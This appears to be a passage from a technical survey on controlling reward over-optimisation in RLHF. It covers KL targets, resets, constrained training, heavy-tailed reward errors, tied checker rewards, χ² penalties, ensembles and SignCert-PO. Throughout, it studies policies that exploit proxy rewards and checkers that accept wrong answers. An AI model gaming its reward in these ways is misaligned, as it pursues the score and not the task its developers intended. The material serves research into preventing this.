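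A controller also doesn't guarantee that a run ends at the chosen distance. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and still discarded any run that finished with a KL divergence above 20 nats. In the researchers' experience, larger divergences coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

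### What a KL target leaves free

A KL target is useful mainly because it makes the reward scale irrelevant. If every score doubles, the controller eventually doubles β, and the tilted policy is the same as before. This helps when the reward model changes during the run. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times in their online experiments, and kept its scale consistent by rescaling it to a variance of one on the reference model's responses.

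Sometimes nobody can work out the reward's scale in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers what a teacher model learned in reinforcement learning to a student model. The student's reward is the log-ratio between the trained teacher and the teacher's starting model. By the formula for the tilted policy, this log-ratio is the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant, and β can't be recovered from the two checkpoints. The method therefore adjusts the student's KL coefficient during training, using the sign of the transferred reward instead of a KL target.

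A KL target fixes only the average over prompts, because all prompts share one β. If half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, β = 0.5 gives an average of 4.25 nats. If the prompts with σ = 2 then fall to a tenth of the mix, a fixed β leaves each prompt's KL divergence unchanged, and the average drops to 1.25 nats. A controller with a target of 4.25 nats instead lowers β to 0.27, which raises the KL divergence on the prompts with σ = 2 from 8 nats to 27. A team that uses a target should keep its mix of prompts steady or set a separate target for each kind.

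The controller also moves the policy all the way to the target KL divergence, even when there is little reward to gain. With σ = 1, a KL divergence of 6 nats corresponds to β = 0.29. If another reward model barely distinguishes the responses and σ is only 0.1, the same β leaves the policy 0.06 nats from the reference model, which seems about right. A controller with a target of 6 nats would cut β to 0.029, and the policy would move that far largely by fitting noise in the reward.

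A policy can keep changing while its KL divergence stays constant. In the example with three kinds of response, best-of-n at its peak had more than twice the true reward of the tilted policy at the same KL divergence. A run held at that distance can keep drifting towards the tilted policy, so its proxy reward rises while its true reward falls. The team therefore has to keep comparing checkpoints after the KL curve has levelled off.

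DPO doesn't sample responses during training, so it can't use them to measure the KL divergence and needs another signal for setting the KL coefficient, β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate β for each comparison at each step. It uses the rule behind decoding-time realignment to estimate how policies trained with slightly different values of β would treat that comparison. The estimate reuses logits that DPO already computes and doesn't depend on other comparisons in the batch.

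### Hard limits and early stopping

With a hard limit, the team saves checkpoints, measures the KL divergence of each, and keeps the last one within the limit. The team can leave out the KL penalty, since Gao and colleagues found that adding one gave no more gold reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence. The team can also stop the run sooner if the signals from the previous section appear.

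Checkpoint spacing determines how much of the KL budget goes unused. If the budget is 6 nats, an unpenalised run crosses it just before step 1,000, and the team saves every 50 steps, the last usable checkpoint is at about 5.4 nats, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The unused 0.6 nats hardly matter, because the true-reward curve is usually flat near its top.

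A policy can meet a limit on average KL, like a target, while being far from the reference model on a few prompts. For example, a policy that is 2 nats away on nine prompts in ten and 42 nats away on the tenth averages 6 nats. The highest per-prompt values are therefore worth logging too.

### Limits on the reward

A team can also limit the proxy reward itself. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* for rewards that combine several models, each scoring one aspect of a response. Each model can become misleading at a different point, so no single stopping point suits them all.

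#### Finding the limits

They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two component rewards. One measured how closely the reply matched a reference reply in wording, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. For true reward they used an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity. They then found the limits as follows:

1. Train policies on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds.
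2. Plot the evaluation score against the component's reward. In both cases it rose and then fell, and the peak gives that component's limit, which they call a proxy point.
3. Fit a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, using only regions with enough data, and take its highest point.

The joint maximum differed from the two peaks measured separately. Moskovitz and colleagues had expected this because the rewards are correlated, so training a policy on one also changes the other. It is therefore not safe to combine limits that were measured separately.

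#### Enforcing them

In one version of the method, training minimises the KL divergence from the reference model, on condition that each reward equals its limit. Each reward gets a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the policy maximises

−KL + Σ multiplier × (reward − limit)

After each update to the policy, the multiplier changes by a small step times (limit − reward). With a limit of 2.0, an average reward of 1.5 and a step of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.05. Once the reward passes its limit, the multiplier falls, and if it becomes negative the policy loses by scoring any higher. Four variants differ in the objective and the condition:

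| Variant | Objective | Condition on each reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-SAT | None | Equal to its limit |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL | At least its limit |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted rewards | At most its limit |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL | Equal to its limit |

In μ-PPO, the multiplier can't fall below zero, so a reward that has passed its limit is ignored rather than pushed back down. It may keep rising if training on the other rewards raises it.

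With a single reward model, this approach has the same exact optimum as a KL penalty, because dividing the objective by the multiplier gives reward minus β × KL, with β equal to one over the multiplier. In the three-response example, a limit of 1.58 on the proxy reward leads to the tilted policy at β = 0.704, where true reward peaks. The KL controller is also closely related, since Moskovitz and colleagues describe the adaptive coefficient in their baseline as effectively a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on KL. The approach is useful when there are several rewards, because training then sets their relative weights as well as the overall strength of the KL penalty.

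The paper reports that the constraints kept each reward model within its useful range and improved the evaluation score. It also tests a gradient-free search method that avoids the preliminary runs by proposing new limits during a single run, guided by periodic measurements of the true reward. Both methods need a measure of true reward that is practical to query often. The experiments covered one small model on one dataset, and no human judged the replies.

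#### A later test as a baseline

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger policy model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They found by experiment the proxy reward at which over-optimisation seemed to begin, and constrained training to stay below it. The gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion.

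The constraint held the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward kept changing. The three-response example shows how this can happen. A policy with an average proxy reward of 1.58 could give 79% good responses and no spurious ones, for a true reward of 1.58, or 40% spurious responses and no good ones, for a true reward of −0.79. Minimising KL should narrow this range of true rewards, but only if the run gets close to the optimum. Dai and colleagues also found that the multipliers made training less stable.

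They had less reason to tune this baseline because they were testing it against their own method, which penalises tokens that a model of the reward data classifies as unsupported at that point in the text. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses without such tokens, and on 58.1% of the other comparisons. This is some evidence that a limit on unfamiliar text would track reward errors better than a limit on either KL or reward.

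### β schedules and moving the reference model

A schedule changes β at planned times, while a reference reset keeps β fixed and replaces the reference model with the current policy. *ProRL* (2025), a method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, used resets to stop the KL term from dominating the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues adopted them from it.

#### What a reset does to the distance

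Just after a reset, the policy and its reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero. From then on, the penalty depends only on the policy's distance from the new reference, so nothing pulls the policy back toward the original model. The next table gives the exact optimum after each stage in the three-response example, with β = 2 throughout. As noted earlier, k stages at the same β are equivalent to a single run at β/k.

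| Stage | Equivalent single β | KL from latest reference | KL from original model | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 4.18 | −0.39 |

A training log that records only the divergence from the latest reference never shows more than 0.19 nats, even though by the fifth stage the policy is 4.2 nats from the original model and worse than it. A team that uses resets should keep a copy of the first reference model, log the distance from it, and treat the number of resets as part of the KL budget.

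#### The comparison

Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed β, a decreasing β and resets, which replaced the reference model every 200 steps, on Reddit summaries. They trained the proxy reward models on 278,496 pairs of responses labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 for the fixed β and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

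| Model | Before RL | Fixed β | Resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also tested, on Pythia 1B only, a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided β by the stage number. Each stage then had the same exact optimum as the corresponding stage with reference resets. The schedule did notably better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets, so the remaining gap must come from the path that training took. They suggest that a new reference keeps the policy near a region that an earlier stage found to be good, whereas the original reference pulls it back towards where training started.

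They also link the improvement to flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely change the reward. After each reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then fell. Most of the fall came after the reward had stopped improving, and the proxy's errors on the policy's responses fell along with the gradient. Longer stages gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward, but stages of 400 steps took too much compute. Resetting as soon as the reward levels off would lose some of this benefit.

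The advantage of resets is less clear on a second dataset, which contains general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for one of the three model sizes, by half a percentage point.

#### Resuming from a trained checkpoint

Many pipelines run DPO first and then reinforcement learning with the DPO model as the new reference. This moves the reference model, although it isn't called a reset. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that a higher β during DPO leads to more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three values of β, and their measure of cumulative damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased.

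This evidence is too weak to justify lowering β in DPO. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The penalty coefficient in the second phase was also proportional to the DPO β, so the runs differed in both phases. The gap between proxy and true reward was mostly negative, which by the paper's definition means proxy reward lagged behind true reward.

### Gradient regularisation

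If flatness makes resets work, training could aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the proxy reward. To estimate the effect, they compute the gradient on a batch, move the parameters a tiny distance along it, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance, shows which way to move to make the gradient smaller. In one mathematics setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

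These are the win rates on the general instructions, with early stopping for every method:

| Restraint | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation came first again in one repetition, but resets won by 42.4% to 40.2% in the other, which had the most accurate reward model.

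The differences were larger when a language model judged school mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% without any restraint. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. The researchers didn't tune either restraint for this task, so a better β might have narrowed the gap between the two.

Gradient regularisation may move the turning point further out, but it doesn't hold the policy at any particular distance, so the policy can still pass that point. The theory behind it assumes that reward errors appear as sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could steer the policy into a broad, flat region where the reward model is wrong, and a small gradient would then be misleading.

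### Which method suits which run

A fixed β is a sensible default when a team has already tested it with the same code, reward model and prompts. It is easy to reproduce, and it keeps the policy near the reference model when moving away would gain little reward.

A KL target is better for comparing random seeds or reward models, or when the reward's scale changes during training. The team should choose the initial β from a short trial run, use a low gain, and plot β alongside the KL divergence, because a β that keeps falling means that the policy is moving farther and farther for each point of reward.

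Early stopping suits a single expensive run for which nobody knows a good β. It needs only frequent checkpoints and a reliable way to compare them. The team can also add a small fixed KL penalty so that the model drifts more slowly near the limit.

Constrained training makes sense when several reward models fail at different points and the team has the resources to measure their limits jointly. With one reward model, a KL limit is simpler and has much the same effect.

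Resets are worth trying when a run with a fixed β has levelled off and its win rate was still rising. The team should compare the policy with the original model before each reset, and stop resetting at the first clear decline. Gradient regularisation is the more promising option when the reward model is weak, but the evidence so far comes from one group and models of up to 3 billion parameters. Until others have tested it, a team using it should also set a limit on the KL divergence from the original model.

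## Reward errors that no coefficient can contain

Fixing β, aiming for a KL target and stopping at a KL limit work only if, at some distance from the reference model, the policy is better and the proxy is still reliable. With some reward errors, no such distance exists. If the proxy gives enormous scores to a few rare responses, a policy can use them to get a high average score while staying very close to the reference model. If the proxy gives a spurious response the same score as a good one, changing β doesn't change their relative probabilities. With other errors a usable distance exists, but KL divergence is a poor guide to it, because it rises little when rare responses become common and doesn't measure which way the policy moves.

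### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards with heavy tails. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. A normal distribution has light tails, and a power law such as 1/t² has heavy ones.

Their first theorem concerns a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean. For any target mean reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. Such a policy raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the mean. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

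Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The reference model then scores above 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A policy that does so once in 1,000 gains at least about 10 points of mean proxy reward. (The actual gain is 20, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000.) Its KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 × log(0.999 / 0.99999999) = 0.0105 nats

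Other thresholds give the same gain at different KL divergences. The last column shows how large β would have to be for the penalty to cancel the gain.

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | β that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 1,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 130,000 |

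The last column grows without limit, so no β is large enough to contain the error. The sum that normalises the tilted policy is infinite at every β, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

True reward hardly changes. A second theorem shows that if true reward has light tails, its mean must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. For a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1, a policy 0.0105 nats away can gain at most √(2 × 0.0105), or 0.145 points, so almost all of the 20 points are error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although true reward need not fall. The policy ends up no better than the reference model, even though its proxy reward is high and its KL divergence seems safe.

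A KL target or a hard limit doesn't help, since the policy in the example has a KL divergence of about a hundredth of a nat. Kwa and colleagues think that true reward under such a limit would probably stay close to the reference model's. They argue informally that once a few extreme responses dominate the average score, a policy raises its score more by making them more extreme than by using the same divergence to improve its ordinary responses.

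The same failure can also occur without a KL penalty, when we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the mean true reward of the kept responses returns to the average over all responses.

These theorems guarantee that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. In a run of two million responses, the reference model would have only a 2% chance of producing one of the 1-in-100-million responses. But it would produce about two responses that score above 1,000, and reinforcing those would be enough to distort the run.

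### Light-tailed errors and independence

With light tails, the outcome depends on whether the error is related to true reward. Write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error, r = t + e. If t and e are independent under the reference model, the tilt splits into two factors:

exp(r/β) = exp(t/β) × exp(e/β)

The first factor is the tilt that a perfect reward would give. The policy therefore reaches the same true reward at each β as it would without any error, and the error only adds KL divergence. If both parts are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and s, true reward rises by 1/β at a cost of (1 + s²)/(2β²) nats. There is no turning point, and a smaller β is always better at the exact optimum. Kwa and colleagues state the limiting result as a theorem. If true reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β goes to zero. (This needs the normalising sum to be finite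 at every β, which fails for exponential tails.)

Independence is the weak assumption here. Suppose true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. For these it adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores now go almost entirely to mediocre responses with lucky noise, so true reward levels off at 1 however low β goes. (Kwa and colleagues give this example with a limit of 0, but the strongest optimisation still favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

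They use dependence to explain an apparent conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who observed over-optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails. The three-response example fits this explanation. Its rewards are bounded, so it has no heavy tail, but all the error is on the worst responses, and true reward peaks at β = 0.704 and falls as β decreases further.

### Testing for heavy tails and capping the score

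Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores of the Llama responses and the smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

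Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for adversarial attacks. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. This result is the opposite of the pattern in the table above.

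This is encouraging for those two models but is weaker evidence about reward models in general. The test also examined the distribution of scores, so the distribution of errors has to be inferred. A model with a limited input length has a largest possible score, so its tail can't be heavy in the strict sense, but that score could still be far enough above the rest to matter in practice.

Bounding the score removes the problem. If all scores lie within a range of width B, a policy K nats from the reference model can raise the mean score by at most B√(K/2), which is 7% of the range at 0.0105 nats. In the power-law example, capping scores at 10 reduces the once-in-1,000 policy's gain from 20 points to 0.008. The KL penalty then outweighs the gain for any β above 0.8, compared with 1,900 without the cap.

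The cap has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the average score doesn't solve the problem, because a policy can still raise the average enough to get nearly the maximum reward with almost no KL divergence.

Capping rewards does harm if extreme outcomes are real. Their example is a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, it would learn to ignore huge gains and losses. Capping is less likely to do harm when the reward represents human preferences between responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose a response that scores 10 points higher 99.995% of the time, so a wider range of scores would add little. A team that introduces a cap should do so before choosing β, because capping changes the scale of the scores. It should also check how many responses reach the cap, because those become ties.

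### Tied rewards

Under the tilted policy, the ratio of response A's probability to response B's is their ratio under the reference model times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), where β is the KL coefficient. If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 at every β. So if a spurious response gets the same score as a good one, changing β can't change the ratio of their probabilities.

Ties are most common when a program marks each answer as accepted or rejected. Suppose that for some prompt, 40% of the reference model's answers are correct, another 10% are wrong but accepted, and the rest are rejected. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0.

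| β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |

In every row, one in five accepted answers is wrong. If all wrong answers are equally bad, lowering β never reduces true reward at the exact optimum, but accuracy can't exceed 80%. If accepted wrong answers do more harm than rejected ones, lowering β may reduce true reward from the start, and it does whenever accepted answers are worse on average than rejected answers.

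Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β goes to zero the tilted policy approaches the reference model restricted to accepted answers. He suggests choosing a target acceptance rate, which is easier to interpret than β. If the reference model's answers pass with probability p, the exact optimum passes with probability q at

β = 1 / (log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p)))

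With a binary reward, raising the acceptance rate from 50% to 95% requires a β of 0.34, and raising it from 10% to 95% requires 0.19. This is a useful way to choose β, provided the team remembers that the reward model can accept incorrect responses.

Dymetman also warns against setting β too low when the network can't represent the restricted reference model exactly. In a toy example with three valid answers, one policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among valid answers. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the penalised objective once β is below about 0.064, so lowering β that far produces a narrower policy for a small gain in validity.

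Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties behave similarly. If a correct answer scores 0.01 higher than a plausible wrong one, the tilt at β = 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer by only 22%.

### What training does to ties

The proof treats the exact optimum for each prompt separately, but one network answers all the prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen's *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested how much this matters with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. The transformer answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong string per problem. Li and colleagues varied how many problems shared the same wrong string while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

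At the exact optimum, the share of accepted answers that are wrong should stay at its starting value of about 13%, but training with a weak KL penalty changed it. When each wrong string passed on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When the same wrong string passed on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% and accuracy was 84%. The share in this second case varied a lot between the ten random seeds, and its median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, though, the share rose in all ten seeds, by 60 percentage points on average.

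This happens because the problems share the network's parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong string is accepted makes that string more likely on every problem, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. To confirm this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the effect no longer depended on how many problems shared the string.

A KL penalty moved training back towards the theoretical result, which was harmful in the favourable case. With one problem per wrong string, raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong share to its starting value of 13% and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. Some of that loss came from rejected answers that remained at this β, but even if every answer passed, a 13% wrong share would limit accuracy to 87%. The penalty preserves the reference model's mixture of correct and wrong answers, so it helps only if training would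 make that mixture worse.

Fixing the checker is the more effective remedy, and which errors a team fixes first can matter more than how many it fixes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong string that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong strings that each passed on only one problem. The first repair raised accuracy more than the second, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The checker's own reward stayed above 0.97 in both cases, so the difference in accuracy could not be seen from the reward.

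The researchers used a tiny model with two-token answers and planted the errors in its initial supervised training data. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a habit, such as asserting a conclusion without support, than an identical string. The result is a reason to look for such habits among accepted answers, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be.

Anyone monitoring ties should compute the share of accepted answers that are wrong for each prompt, then average across prompts. The share pooled over all accepted answers can change even at the exact optimum, because training raises acceptance more on some prompts than on others. In the multiplication task, this effect alone added almost 6 percentage points to the pooled share.

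### Chi-squared divergence as the distance

KL divergence charges for the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is why a policy can make very rare responses common at a low price. χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = the average of π(y)/ref(y) over the policy's responses, minus 1

In the power-law example, the once-in-1,000 policy has a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats but a χ² divergence of 100. Raising the threshold from 10,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence almost to zero but leaves the χ² divergence at 100.

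The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far any average can move. If a reward has standard deviation σ under the reference model, its mean can change by at most σ√χ². This holds for the proxy's error too, so a heavy-tailed error can't produce a large gain at a small distance as long as its variance is finite. (A tail of 1/t³ qualifies, and one of 1/t² just fails to.)

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues rests on the same idea. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's responses, and measure both in standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, whose mean can't rise by more than √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². It follows that

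gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

A penalty on χ² also changes the shape of the optimum. Maximising expected proxy reward minus λχ², where λ is the coefficient, gives

π(y) = ref(y) × (r(y) − c) / (2λ), or zero if r(y) is below c

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. These are the results for the three-response example, whose true reward never exceeds 0.97 under a KL penalty:

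| λ | Good | Spurious | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 54% | 1.0% | 1.07 |
| 0.101 | 98% | 2.0% | 1.92 |
| 0.051 | 97% | 2.9% | 1.88 |
| 0.011 | 90% | 10% | 1.60 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 50% | −0.02 |

The best true reward is about twice as high, and halving the coefficient from its best value reduces that reward by only 2%. At λ = 0.101, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 1.3 points over the reference model, and the actual gain is 1.7. Spurious responses still take over eventually, so λ still needs tuning, but the safe range is much wider.

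χ² works well in this example because good responses are common and spurious ones are rare. When good responses are rare, χ² penalises the change a team wants. A policy that always gives a solution the reference model finds once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference, but a χ² divergence of almost a million. χ² therefore suits training that refines what a model already does fairly often, and is poorly suited to discovering new behaviour.

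χ² is also hard to estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, a tilted policy 10 nats away has a χ² divergence of e²⁰, or about 485 million, while the typical probability ratio in a sample is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Almost the whole average comes from responses too rare to appear in a batch. And the guarantee depends on ρ, which a team has to measure on the reference model's responses, where a modest sample can miss the spurious ones altogether.

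A KL coefficient can't be converted into a χ² one, so a team that changes the measure has to sweep λ from scratch.

### Reward-model ensembles

Both divergences penalise a step towards better responses as much as an equally large step towards spurious ones. To distinguish the two, the reward itself has to be lower where it is unreliable. One way is to train several reward models and lower the reward for responses on which they disagree.

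In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five models all give a good response 2 points. Four of them give a spurious response 4 points, and the fifth gives it −2. The spurious response's mean score is 2.8, its lowest score is −2, and its mean minus half the variance is −0.08. Using the mean still ranks it above the good response but delays the damage. In the three-response example, spurious responses would become as common as good ones at β = 0.17 instead of 0.435. The other two rules rank it below the ordinary response, so lowering β can only help. If all five models give it 4 points, none of the rules makes any difference.

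Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles without a KL penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. A team that adopts an ensemble should therefore repeat its sweep of β and include smaller values. Otherwise it keeps the policy too close to its starting point to benefit from the additional reward models.

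The factor of 20 may not carry over. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) later tested the variance rule with three smaller reward models, and it did worse than a single reward model in four of six settings. In one setting, the policy trained with it beat the reference summaries only 6% of the time, compared with 16% before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues used smaller models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't help in that setting.

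Ensembles also miss errors that all their members share. According to Ono and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every member rewards it. A held-out reward model trained on the same labels has the same weakness.

### Linking the uncertainty penalty to β

The variance rule has a weight of its own, which a team has to tune alongside β. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that ties the two together. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of plausible rewards for a response with a worse one, at a cost of β per nat of KL divergence. The policy then trains on the resulting worst case:

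effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) over the plausible rewards)

This approaches the mean of the ensemble as β grows and the lowest score as β goes to zero. If the plausible rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with a weight of 1/(2β). All three of Coste and colleagues' rules are therefore versions of this formula.

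Lowering β would strengthen both the pull towards high scores and the penalty on disputed ones. The spurious response above has a mean score of 2.8 and a variance of 5.76, so by the normal formula its effective reward is below the good response's 2 points at any β under 3.6.

The normal formula can also overshoot. At β = 0.5 it gives the same response a score of −2.96, lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −1.2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to a single low score. But with five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

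Their paper is theoretical, and they use the same β for the adversary and the policy only for simplicity. In the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, a variance weight of 0.5 worked best, but the formula would set the weight at 50 for the β of 0.01 that they used in reinforcement learning. Until someone tests the link between β and the variance weight, a team should retune the weight whenever β changes rather than take its value from the formula.

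### SignCert-PO and its β sweep

Ono and colleagues look for unreliable scores using a single reward model. In the GRPO variants, a response becomes more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model that would move a response to the other side of that average.

A reward model's last layer turns a vector of features into a score. For each response, Ono and colleagues divide the gap between its score and the group average by the distance between its features and the group's average features. The result, the radius, is the smallest change to the last layer that would close the gap. The method then multiplies the response's push on the policy by

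1 − ε / radius

where ε is set so that a chosen fraction of each batch has a smaller radius than ε. Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, at feature distances of 1 and 5. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1, so at ε = 0.2 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1. The first response gets a weaker push upwards. The second, which is unusual for its group, becomes less likely despite its good score.

Tests on summarization and general instructions used policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with gold models as judges. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings and took no longer per step than ordinary training. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons and was weakest.

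The β sweep used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold reward than ordinary training at the same β. At 0.01, it won 60% of comparisons, while ordinary training won 21%. Without SignCert-PO, gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then fell, and even that peak was below the final level with SignCert-PO.

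SignCert-PO widens the range of β that works but doesn't replace the KL penalty. The sweep stopped at β = 0.01, where ordinary training was still doing badly, so we can't tell from it how the method compares with ordinary training at a well-chosen β. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the ordinary KL penalty over higher coefficients and reached 62% with the same policy model on the same kind of summaries. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the 39-point gap at β = 0.01 probably overstates what SignCert-PO would add to a tuned run.

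Like ensembles, the method also misses the error when the reward model strongly and consistently prefers a spurious response. The radius is then large, so the method leaves the push toward that response almost unchanged.

### Penalising unfamiliar text

A reward model can be confidently wrong about text unlike anything in its training data. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise unfamiliar text, whether or not its score looks uncertain.

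They keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the responses in the comparison data, together with the usual preference loss. The model then returns both a score and an estimate of how likely each token was in that data. During PPO, a second network predicts the eventual reward from each partial response. Whenever a token has no support in the comparison data, Dai and colleagues set that prediction to the lowest possible value, and otherwise leave it alone. They prove that the ideal version of this procedure finds the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. (A language model gives almost every token some probability, so in practice "no support" has to mean a probability below a cutoff.)

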